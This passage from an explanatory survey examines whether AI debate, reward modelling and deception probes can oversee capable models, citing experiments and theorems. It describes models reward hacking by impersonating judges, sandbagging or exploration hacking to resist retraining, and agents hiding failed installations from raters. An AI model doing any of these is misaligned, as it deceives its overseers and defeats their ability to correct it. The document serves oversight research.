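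The guarantee depends on which questions μ contains. These could be the questions that people normally meet or the questions that trained debaters put to them, which may be very different. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of the ordinary questions in their field. Debaters who learn which ones people get wrong could steer every debate towards them, and the judges would then be wrong every time, although their error rate on ordinary questions was still 1%. Developers can learn the distribution of debaters' questions by recording them, but they would still have to assume a limit on the judges' errors within it.

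A good condition on human judges should be sensible in advance, verifiable by experiment and useful for proving theorems. Critics of the ε condition object that it can't be verified by experiment, because nobody can count human errors on questions without ground truth. One reply is that developers can pay for better answers, such as from a team of experts with more time, and count how often the ordinary judges disagree with them. This would give a rough idea of ε but miss any errors that the experts share. Another reply is to raise ε until debate stops being useful for the task, then lower it slightly. This finds the highest error rate that the protocol can protect against while remaining useful, but people may err more often than that.

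Critics have also pointed out that a single question may depend on a tiny share of all human judgements. The opponent could then use its allowance to overrule every judgement that matters to that question, and an honest prover would lose. An ε that is small across a whole field can therefore be far too large for a single topic.

### Experiments with human judges

Human judgements enter at every stage of alignment training, yet Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, describe the cognitive and social properties of these judgements as "strikingly under-examined". Many experiments on debate have given the debaters a text that the judge could not see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), for example, the debaters had read a science-fiction story and the judge had not. Human judges in that study were more accurate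 than AI judges under every protocol. Withholding the text tests whether debate can bring out hidden facts, but a person supervising a very capable system may have all the facts and still be unable to assess them.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without hidden text. It used 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in three short turns. Across five experiments, 507 people chose a statement before and after the debate. Carro and colleagues selected participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

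Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate about the statement. When a single AI "consultant" argued for one statement, which was false half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance, while judges' confidence rose. Debate therefore helped, but mainly by raising accuracy from below the 50% expected from guessing to a little above it. A training signal that is wrong more than 40% of the time would be poor unless the errors were random.

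Combining judges' votes helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted each judge's vote by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Judges who were at least 85% confident after reading a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample. Developers could discard less confident verdicts, though debaters in training might then learn to make judges confident.

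People can also seem to be supervising a model when they are mostly trusting it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed an earlier study in which people with an AI assistant did better than either people or the assistant alone. They suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and accepts those of a 75%-accurate model for the rest. If the model is equally accurate on the questions the person can and can't answer, the pair will be right 85% of the time, even though the person catches none of the model's mistakes on the questions they can't answer. Once the model knows everything the person knows, this strategy is no more accurate than the model alone.

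In one of Recchia and colleagues' own experiments, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that they knew was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which improved accuracy where the model was wrong, but not overall. In the other experiment, people checked the model's written answers by searching online, some with research guidance from the same model. With or without guidance, they became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply only to these simple protocols and provide little evidence about better ones. But the results do show that extra research by a judge is not always a safeguard.

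### Experiments with AI judges

Training requires far more verdicts than people can give, so the sketch uses a model that imitates human judges. It therefore also requires that the imitation have no large systematic errors of its own. The judge model might also misrepresent human judgement deliberately, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Buhl and colleagues hope to rule this out by testing whether the judge is capable of such deception.

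Carro and colleagues also showed their debates to AI judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be due to chance (p = 0.068). The larger models' training data probably included many of the facts, so they had less to gain from a debate than people did, and they ended up more accurate than people. The experiment shows that the same debate can move people and models in different directions, so developers cannot assume that an AI judge will respond as a person would, but it does not show that people are better judges.

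Adding more AI judges did not reliably help. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, judges who held a correct minority view changed their answer during discussion 16.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for judges who held an incorrect minority view. In panels of different models with different personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion favoured the correct answer. Copies of one model can share the same blind spot, and adding more copies does not remove it.

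In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied what makes an AI judge benefit from debate. A stronger model answered programming problems or abstract puzzles, a critic from the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge marked the answer right or wrong. Ground truth was available for every task. They scored the judge's verdicts out of 100, giving right and wrong answers equal weight, and compared this score with the judge's score when only the answer's author argued. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of five model pairs and made no measurable difference for the other two.

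In three of the five critic-judge pairs, debate reduced how often the judge accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once a critic was present, treating the critic's opinion as testimony to summarize. Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers check for both conditions before relying on debate. However, five pairs is a small sample, and checking for these conditions requires tasks with known correct answers.

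Neither of these studies trained the debaters, which would have given them an opportunity to learn a particular judge's weaknesses. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that when a model trains on AI verdicts without reference answers, those verdicts do not necessarily reflect whether answers are correct. The result is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high rewards without doing what the developers wanted.

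Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic can prevent this. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the rewards. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share in its favour. In debate, the critic received the rest. They used the correct answers only to measure progress.

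Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic, and did so in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% rather than 72.6%, and stayed near that peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. The stability may matter more than the two extra points, because developers who don't have the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training before accuracy falls.

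But this success depended on limiting each critique to at most 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote at great length and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They contrast their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise the correct verdict itself. So a critic that can recognise the truth may still struggle to convince the judge.

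These debates were short exchanges about a whole answer, not recursive debates that end in one small claim. A judge may find a small claim easier to assess, which is the purpose of recursion in the theory. But a recursive debate also gives debaters more freedom to choose which claim the judge sees, and the experiments did not test how they would use that freedom.

### How a correct verdict can mislead

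Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters usually have several honest ways to win and can choose among them for their own reasons. In their example, a debater can prove that a bridge is unsafe with evidence selected to suggest that poor maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also comes to believe something about maintenance that nobody debated.

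Holland and colleagues show mathematically how this can happen in a debate where one side reports a probability at each step and the other may challenge it. The judge must allow small errors, because even honest debaters can only estimate the probabilities. A debater can therefore shift every report slightly in one direction without losing. Each shift reveals very little about the hidden topic, but over a long debate the shifts can add up to a lot of information.

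Their partial remedy lets the opponent challenge the average error over many recent steps. Honest errors go in both directions and mostly cancel out, while a persistent slant remains. Averaging over 100 steps can expose a slant about a tenth the size of one detectable from a single step. This makes the judge's work harder and addresses only this one way of slanting a debate. The research agent could write a paper in which every sentence is true but the selection of results leads the company to a bad decision. Buhl and colleagues recognise that their debates about finished papers might miss such problems, and they also rely partly on debating the agent's individual actions.

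### Whether training finds the best strategy

Even a perfect judge can reward only what the debaters try. Buhl and colleagues therefore divide claim 1 into three parts. First, models that play the equilibrium must exist and be of realistic size, which a proof can show. Second, training must have settled at a point where small changes no longer help either debater. Third, that point must be close to the global equilibrium, where no change of any size would help either debater much.

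Developers can check whether training has settled by matching each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent, as Kenton and colleagues did. If a later solver does better against the same critic, the solver is still learning. By this measure, the critic stopped improving after about a quarter of training and the solver after about 40%. But the comparison only covers strategies the models had already learned, so it cannot reveal a better strategy that neither had tried.

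Training could fail in ordinary ways and never find such a strategy. Buhl and colleagues' evidence that training could find the equilibrium in reasonable time comes from much simpler games, whose moves fit in a table. They also warn that turning what a model knows from experience into step-by-step arguments might require enormous trees of claims, which would slow training.

Exploration hacking is harder to rule out because the model causes the failure. Suppose a debater could give a good counterargument but withholds it to keep people from learning about it. If it has a one-in-a-billion chance of using the counterargument at each of ten million opportunities in training, there is only about a 1% chance that the counterargument will ever appear. In one common training method, a model answers the same question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average.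 If every answer omits the counterargument, none earns the extra reward for using it.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines exploration hacking by two features. The model almost never produces the highly rewarded behaviour on some of its training questions, and it can do so, for example when the question is worded slightly differently. The second feature separates exploration hacking from inability. Rewards alone may not distinguish the two, since rewards can stay flat in both cases. A model may also let its rewards rise and then level off below its true ability.

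To find out whether models could resist training in this way, Jang and colleagues built model organisms that held back on chosen tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to recover the missing ability. Some of the models kept performing badly on those tasks throughout training, but performed normally on others. Models that had only been instructed to hold back were much easier to retrain. This helps to interpret a more hopeful result from Kenton and colleagues, who instructed their solver to give wrong answers and found that training soon overrode the instruction. They acknowledge that an instruction is a weak substitute for a tendency acquired in training.

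Jang and colleagues could usually detect their model organisms by having another AI model examine their outputs. Adding a little random noise to the organisms' weights sometimes restored the hidden ability, and training on examples of good work restored it quickly. Jang and colleagues call these results encouraging but expected, because the models reasoned openly about holding back and had learned to do so through narrow training. Good examples may also be unavailable when a task is beyond human experts. Current frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing exploration without any such training, if they have enough information about how they are being trained. Jang and colleagues found that the main thing these models lacked was the tendency to act on that reasoning.

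### Exploration guarantees

Buhl and colleagues want an *exploration guarantee*, which is evidence that a model is not missing out on large rewards by avoiding certain strategies. Developers would only have to show that the model could not reach a much better strategy, without having to define scheming or read the model's intentions.

One proposal is to take many attempts from a weaker, trusted model and keep the best. If that attempt beats the trained agent, the agent has missed something. If it does not, developers learn only that the agent is at least as good as the best of those attempts. An agent that outperforms people could still be hiding a strategy that no trusted model would find. A second model could instead predict how much the agent would improve with more exploration, but developers could trust its predictions only if they had cases where they knew what full exploration achieves.

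Another proposal is to hold one debater fixed and continue training its opponent. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that it had no obvious weakness for the opponent to exploit. But if the opponent is a copy of the same model, it may avoid the same moves as the fixed debater. The remaining proposals are to study model organisms and to analyse the network itself, for instance by estimating which additional training data would change the reward most. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect a solution to need new methods for looking inside models. None of the proposals yet provides a robust guarantee.

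A guarantee would also be of limited use without a reliable judge. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, the critic explored successfully and found that long critiques win. More thorough exploration makes debaters more likely to find any weakness the judge has.

### Which of these conditions can be checked

Researchers can directly measure whether training has settled, but whether M would find the truth is open to argument. Experts can say whether conclusions in their field break down into steps that a person can judge, and they can look for words whose meaning changes between branches. However, no experiment can compare M's answers with truths that nobody knows.

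Developers can test a judge's reliability indirectly by training debaters on problems with ground truth, collecting the questions that reach the judge, and measuring how often the judge is wrong about them. The debaters should be trained because a judge that does well against untrained ones may have weaknesses that only training would expose. Developers must then argue that the judge would do as well on questions without ground truth. This is hard to defend for research plans or value judgements, where it is harder than in mathematics to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. Developers also cannot check the judge's answers to such questions for mistakes that every available judge shares.

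Simple exploration hacking can also be tested indirectly, since the model organisms show which forms of it existing methods catch. No one can currently check the condition for a capable model that hides its reasoning and leaves no examples of what it can really do. Nor can anyone check for slanted arguments in general, although a reviewer can test for a particular slant that someone has thought of.

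If judges share an error, or a model avoids the strategy that would expose a false claim, debate can reward the false answer, and further training may reinforce it. The research agent's safety therefore depends on how reliable the judges are and how well the model explores during training.

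## Reward modelling: whether choices reveal wants and the learned score can be trusted

In reward modelling, people only say which of two outputs they prefer, which demands less of them than deciding which side of a debate is right. A system trained on a reward model's scores will do what people want only if those choices reveal what they want and the scores stay accurate for the outputs that training produces.

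### From choices to a score

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), developers usually begin by training a model to imitate good answers written by people. They then show raters pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer each rater prefers. In one pair from a public dataset, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The preferred answer names Cyril Ramaphosa in a full sentence and advises checking a recent source. The rater may have chosen it for the name, the detail or the advice, and the recorded choice doesn't show which.

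The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit it to the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

Pr[A preferred to B] = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. The odds in favour of A are e^(r(A) − r(B)) to 1. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between scores affect the result, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. A high score therefore shows that an answer is better than the alternatives, but the answer may still be bad.

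The formula depends on three conditions. Each answer must have one underlying score that sums up everything raters care about in it. A rater's chance of choosing one answer over another must depend on the difference between the two answers' scores in the way the formula specifies. And raters must be similar enough for developers to pool their choices as if one person had made them all.

### Preferences that no single score can represent

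Suppose three raters compare three answers. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the pooled preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in an 18th-century study of voting.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a cycle with the same proportions to show why no score can fit it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the logarithm of the odds equals the difference between two scores, and around a circle the differences cancel out:

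(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

The observed odds are 2 to 1 at each step, so their logarithms add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. A reward model fits these odds best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts an even split for every pair. This loses information, although there may be no right answer to recover. Whichever answer the trained system gives, two of the three raters would have preferred one of the others.

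A more detailed reward model does not solve the problem. The model converts each answer into a list of features before scoring it, so two answers with the same features get the same score. If the list is short, answers that raters can tell apart may be scored as if they were identical. Adding features separates those answers but leaves the model with more preference cycles to fit. Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds on the error from each source, and in experiments with people's preferences among jokes and types of sushi, the total error was often smallest at an intermediate number of features.

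Pooling raters can make the formula fail even when they all have the same preferences. Suppose all raters think A is better than B and B is better than C, but half of them always pick the better answer while the other half pick at random. The better answer then wins 75% of the time in every pair, or odds of 3 to 1. Under the formula, odds multiply along a chain, so A should beat C by 9 to 1, or 90% of the time, but the true figure is still 75%. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores predict about 68% for A against B and for B against C, and 82% for A against C. These scores rank the answers correctly but get the gaps between them wrong, which matters because the gaps also affect training.

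Developers also cannot work out from pairwise choices what mixture of raters produced them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a theorem to this effect and adds that identifying the mixture takes rankings of at least three answers. Suppose two groups of raters compare a short, a medium and a long answer to the same question. In the first group, half the raters prefer them in that order and half in the reverse order. In the second, nobody cares about length and everyone chooses at random. Every pair splits evenly in both groups, so the reward model gives the three answers equal scores. This is harmless in the second group, but in the first it hides the fact that a long answer is the worst option for half the raters, while the medium answer is a compromise that nobody likes least. Rankings would reveal the difference, because nobody in the first group would put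 the medium answer first, while about a third of the second group would.

Training can also turn a slight majority into a uniform result. If 51% of raters prefer A to B and training only maximises the score, the trained model answers A every time. Raheja and Pochhi cite work showing that such training disproportionately affects groups with few members in the data. Before fitting a model, developers must decide whose wants the score should represent, such as the average person's, a subgroup's or each individual user's. Liu and colleagues consider this decision harder than fitting a more elaborate model.

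Some newer methods do without a single score. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) compares two of them. Nash learning looks for a mixture of answers that no rival mixture would beat on average, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. The paper's own method repeatedly replaces an answer with another that people would probably prefer. The paper also defines a measure of how far preferences depart from a score, which is roughly the largest error left in the log-odds after fitting the best possible scores. The measure is zero if the Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly, and ln 2 for the three-answer cycle, which is as large as the log-odds themselves. When it is small, both methods give nearly the same result as ordinary reward modelling, with a small correction. These methods can represent cycles, but when they learn from pooled choices,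 they still combine the preferences of people who want different things.

### Telling wants from mistakes

A common way to allow for careless raters is to multiply the score difference by a number β, which measures how reliably a rater's choices follow the scores. A rater with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a large β almost always picks the higher-scoring answer. But β could also be negative. A rater with β = −1 and scores −r makes the same choices as a rater with β = 1 and scores r, because the two minus signs cancel.

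Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is not specific to one formula. They split a person into a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is the rule that turns wants into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. Behaviour is then p(R). For any planner p, they define an opposite planner −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. It follows that

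(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A rational person who wants R and a perfectly anti-rational person who wants the opposite therefore behave identically in every situation. Many less extreme explanations also fit. Suppose a rater always picks the longer of two answers:

| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses | What a system serving those wants should write |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers | Picks the wanted answer | Long answers |
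| Short answers | Always picks the unwanted answer | Short answers |
| Nothing in particular | Picks the longer answer out of habit | Anything |
| Correct answers | Mistakes length for correctness | Correct answers of any length |

More comparisons of the same kind will not help, because all four explanations predict the same choices. Telling the rater which answer is correct would not settle the question either. A rater who wanted correct answers all along would change their choice, but so would one who wants long answers and gives in to pressure from experts. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Whatever an AI system then does, its shortfall under some compatible reward function is at least half the worst possible.

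When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running an explanation's planner on its reward function reproduces the person's behaviour, so no complete explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Some absurd explanations come close to that minimum. In one, the person wants nothing, and the planner is a list of what they do. In another, the person gets one point for doing whatever they actually do and zero for anything else, and always takes the action with the most points. Reversing both the wants and the planner in any explanation adds only a few symbols to the program, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a person's true wants from their exact opposite.

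A sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is, so a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd ones. In one experiment on a bias called anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's behaviour, including the prices they offered, does not reveal how much of each price was a mistake. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are short, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly, but they only conjecture that the sensible one is longer.

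The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two theories make the same predictions, evidence never changes their relative probability. This hardly matters in physics, where either theory will do for making predictions. It matters a great deal for preferences, because a system that maximises a reward function R would do the opposite of one that maximises −R.

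People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which nobody could learn from observation alone. One such assumption might be that people usually choose closer to what they want when they have more time and better information. This would rule out the anti-rational explanation and give developers a way to correct hasty ratings, though they would still have to decide how much time and information is enough.

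The Bradley–Terry model makes the normative assumption that raters tend to choose what they want and that their errors are random. This assumption rules out the worst explanations of raters' choices, which is why reward models work as well as they do. But human errors are often systematic. If raters consistently mistake length or confidence for quality, the reward model learns to reward length and confidence, and more ratings from the same people reinforce the error. Armstrong and Mindermann think the Bradley–Terry assumption is too strong and that weaker ones might still let developers learn the rest from data.

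### Raters who see only part of the work

Evaluators' mistakes are easier to study than most when they come from a false belief about what the AI system did. In an early experiment, evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only between the camera and the ball, because it looked like a grasp.

Consider an agent that has to install some software, and suppose that the first attempt fails. The agent can fix the fault, which takes time and leaves error messages in the log. Or it can suppress the messages and stop. The rater sees only the log. A program that works first time is worth 10 points to the rater, one that works after a delay is worth 8, and a broken one is worth 0. When the log is clean, the rater believes there is a 90% chance that everything worked first time and a 10% chance that the agent hid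 a failure. The two options then look like this to the rater:

Fixing the error: 8

Hiding the error: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the rater chooses hiding over fixing 73% of the time. A rater who could see the broken program would choose fixing more than 99.9% of the time. The reward model learns to score hiding one point higher than fixing, and training makes hiding more common. The rater's choices were reasonable, and the 90% estimate may even have been accurate when rating began, becoming wrong only as the agent learned to produce more clean logs by hiding failures. If the rater noticed this and lowered the estimate below 80%, they would choose fixing more often than hiding.

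*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a similar example and proves a general result. Suppose that what happened fully determines what raters see, and that training finds the behaviour that looks best to them. If that behaviour is not actually the best, it has at least one of two faults. The first, deceptive inflation, is leading raters to overestimate the results more than they would under the best behaviour. The second, overjustification, is sacrificing real value to keep raters from underestimating the results, as when an agent prints a long log nobody wants only to prove that it did the work. More suspicion from raters discourages hidden errors but encourages unnecessary proof.

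If developers knew what raters believed about an output, they could correct scores based on mistaken beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an output by its features and assumes that a rater's score is the sum of the values of the features the rater believes are present. Suppose two programs both work and both contain a security hole. A rater notices the hole in the first program and gives it −7, but misses the hole in the second and gives it 3. A developer who knows what the rater believed can infer that working code is worth 3 points and a security hole −10, and can therefore correct the second program's score to −7.

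This works because the rater noticed a security hole at least once. If the rater had missed every hole, the ratings would be consistent with any score for holes, even a positive one, and a system trained on them might learn to add holes. Lang and Forré show that the ratings determine the correct scores if, roughly speaking, raters' beliefs about the outputs they see cover every combination of features that can occur. So raters have to spot each kind of problem sometimes, but they don't need to understand every output.

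The method also requires developers to know which features an output really has and which ones the rater believed it had. Both are hard to determine, and nobody has a complete list of the features people care about. Lang and Forré suggest taking the true features from a capable model's internal representations, and the believed features from the same model's representations when it is prompted to think like a typical human evaluator. They call the idea preliminary and did not test it. The idea would also make reward modelling depend on whether a model's internal representations mean what researchers think they mean.

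Even perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs may not be enough. In Lang and colleagues' installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the ratings can't show whether the rater would object to the suppression. Lang and colleagues also tested training that accounts for the simulated rater's beliefs, using four small simulations where ordinary training chose the wrong behaviour every time. It found the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. They prove that when the ratings do determine the scores, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the result, so a good approximation of those beliefs would be useful.

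### What training does to an accurate score

Even if raters make no systematic mistakes and the reward model predicts their choices well on a test set, training can go wrong. Training searches for outputs with high scores, and some outputs score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. Liu and colleagues write the true value of an output as the predicted score plus an error. The average error on the test set may be tiny, but training moves the model being trained towards outputs whose scores are much too high. Many of these may have been rare or absent among the outputs raters compared.

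Developers usually limit this movement with a penalty. Training maximises

average score − τ × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(score/τ), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Under this formula, one rare scoring error can make a bad answer common. Suppose the original model gives a certain bad answer once in 10,000 attempts. The reward model wrongly scores it at 10 and ranks all the other answers correctly, with scores close to 0. The bad answer appears in about one in 5,000 test comparisons, so a test of 1,000 comparisons has an 82% chance of missing it. With τ at 1, training multiplies the answer's weight by e^10, or about 22,000. Its weight becomes 2.2, compared with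 about 1 for all other answers together, so the trained model gives the bad answer 69% of the time. Doubling τ would cut this to about 1.5% but would also weaken the effect of all correct score differences.

The same error does less harm under a weaker search. Instead of training, developers can have the original model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. The chance that the bad answer is among them is only 0.16% with 16 answers, but 63% with 10,000. A fixed test set can't show whether a reward model is accurate enough, because that depends on how hard developers optimise against it.

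Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in an artificial setting with ground truth. One fixed "gold" reward model took the place of human raters. They trained other reward models on its choices, optimised language models against these proxies, and then scored the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the curve

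gain = d × (α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β). If the formula holds that far, a model that has moved about 7.4 times as far as the peak, measured by KL divergence, is no better than when training began.

Larger language models performed better overall but gained less from optimisation, and the gap between their proxy and gold scores grew about as much as it did for smaller models. Adding a KL penalty let a model reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but made no measurable difference to the gold score. In that setting, the penalty was no better than stopping early. But to stop at the right time, developers need to know when the gold score peaks, and they have no gold score outside an artificial setting.

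These measurements are from 2022 and used much weaker models than today's, but the pattern has appeared in other settings. Some methods train a language model directly on human choices, with no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that the same formula described how often GPT-4 preferred these models' answers to human ones. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the amount of preference data and the permitted divergence as two separate budgets, but accurate scaling laws are still a goal of that research. Kenton and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2026 when they trained a model on an AI judge's verdicts without a critic.

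Accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, is also an incomplete guide to how fast a language model will learn. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give almost the same score to all the answers that the language model is likely to write. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time needed to improve by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance in these scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long. In their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a less accurate reward model sometimes produced better results than the ground truth reward itself, because its scores were more spread out. The same reward model may suit one language model and not another, because the variance depends on which answers the language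 model is likely to write. Developers who choose a reward model by accuracy alone may therefore end up with slow training, although low variance does not make training dangerous.

One remedy for overoptimisation is to train several reward models and average their scores. Another is to subtract points where a score is uncertain. Both make it harder for training to exploit errors peculiar to one model, but they don't help much with an error that all the reward models share. If every rater believes that a clean log means a successful installation, every reward model trained on their choices will give high scores, with little uncertainty, to outputs that hide errors.

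### What experiments and experts can settle

Developers can partly test the choice model using the choices themselves. If the same raters compare all three pairs in many sets of three answers, the log-odds of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A in each set should add up to zero, apart from sampling error. Full rankings can show whether an even split comes from indifference or disagreement. Having raters judge the same pairs again would help separate careless raters from careful ones. But passing these tests shows only that a score predicts what people choose.

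When people can judge the trained model's outputs, developers can directly test whether the reward model's score is still reliable after optimisation. They collect new comparisons of those outputs and check whether raters still agree with the reward model. When people can't judge the outputs, researchers can only test this indirectly. They can repeat the gold-model experiment or use tasks with ground truth, then argue that true quality would peak at a similar point in the case they care about.

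Raters' beliefs are open to dispute, and cognitive scientists are best placed to study them. They can ask raters what they think an agent did, include logs with known hidden failures, and measure how often raters notice these failures and how their trust changes with experience. Such experiments give evidence about errors that the researchers know about. To judge whether raters hold the same kinds of false belief about work that nobody fully understands, researchers have to rely on theories of attention and trust.

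However many choices developers collect, they cannot tell from those alone which choices reflect what people want and which are mistakes. If raters prefer answers that flatter them, for example, further ratings will not show whether they want flattery or have a weakness for it. Whether developers train the flattery out or leave it in, they are relying on a view about what people really want. What people say on reflection, or whether they later regret a choice, can help, but only on the assumption that reflection and regret are better guides to their wants than the original choice was, which psychologists and philosophers can argue for.

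## Probing: whether a probe reads what the model believes

A rater who sees only a clean log cannot tell whether an agent installed the software or hid a failure. The agent's network may still encode what happened, and a probe might be able to read it there. Probes are cheap to run, and they could in principle catch a lie that nobody would recognise from the text. But a probe's score is evidence about what a model believes only under four conditions:

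1. The model has a belief about the matter.
2. The activations that the probe reads encode this belief in a form the probe can pick up.
3. The labels in the probe's training data are right, so the examples marked as lies really are lies.
4. The encoding is the same in the cases that matter as in the training data.

The same conditions apply to probes for other properties, such as whether a model recognises that it is being tested.

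### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer has a separate list of activations for every token. A linear probe multiplies each number in one of these lists by its own weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

Pr[lie] = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, w·h is the sum of each activation times its weight, and b is a constant. Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights 1.5 and 1, and b is −1. The total is then 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the probability is 73%. Training finds the w and b that make the labels on a set of examples most probable, and it doesn't change the language model.

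Probes are often trained on pairs of instructions. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world, then supplied the same factual sentence as its reply in both cases. The probe learned to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each sentence so that the probe could not react to whether the sentence turned out to be true.

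The label in this recipe records an instruction, and researchers hope the probe will generalise from it to lying. They usually measure success by the AUROC, the chance that a random lie gets a higher score than a random honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means honest answers tend to score higher than lies. When Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choices of layer, facts and tokens each explained less than 3%. On a test in which models come under pressure to contradict facts they know, the standard pair scored 0.374, while a pair written for lies under pressure scored 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues advise developers to match the probe to the threat, which requires knowing what kind of lie to expect.

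### The truth or the expected answer

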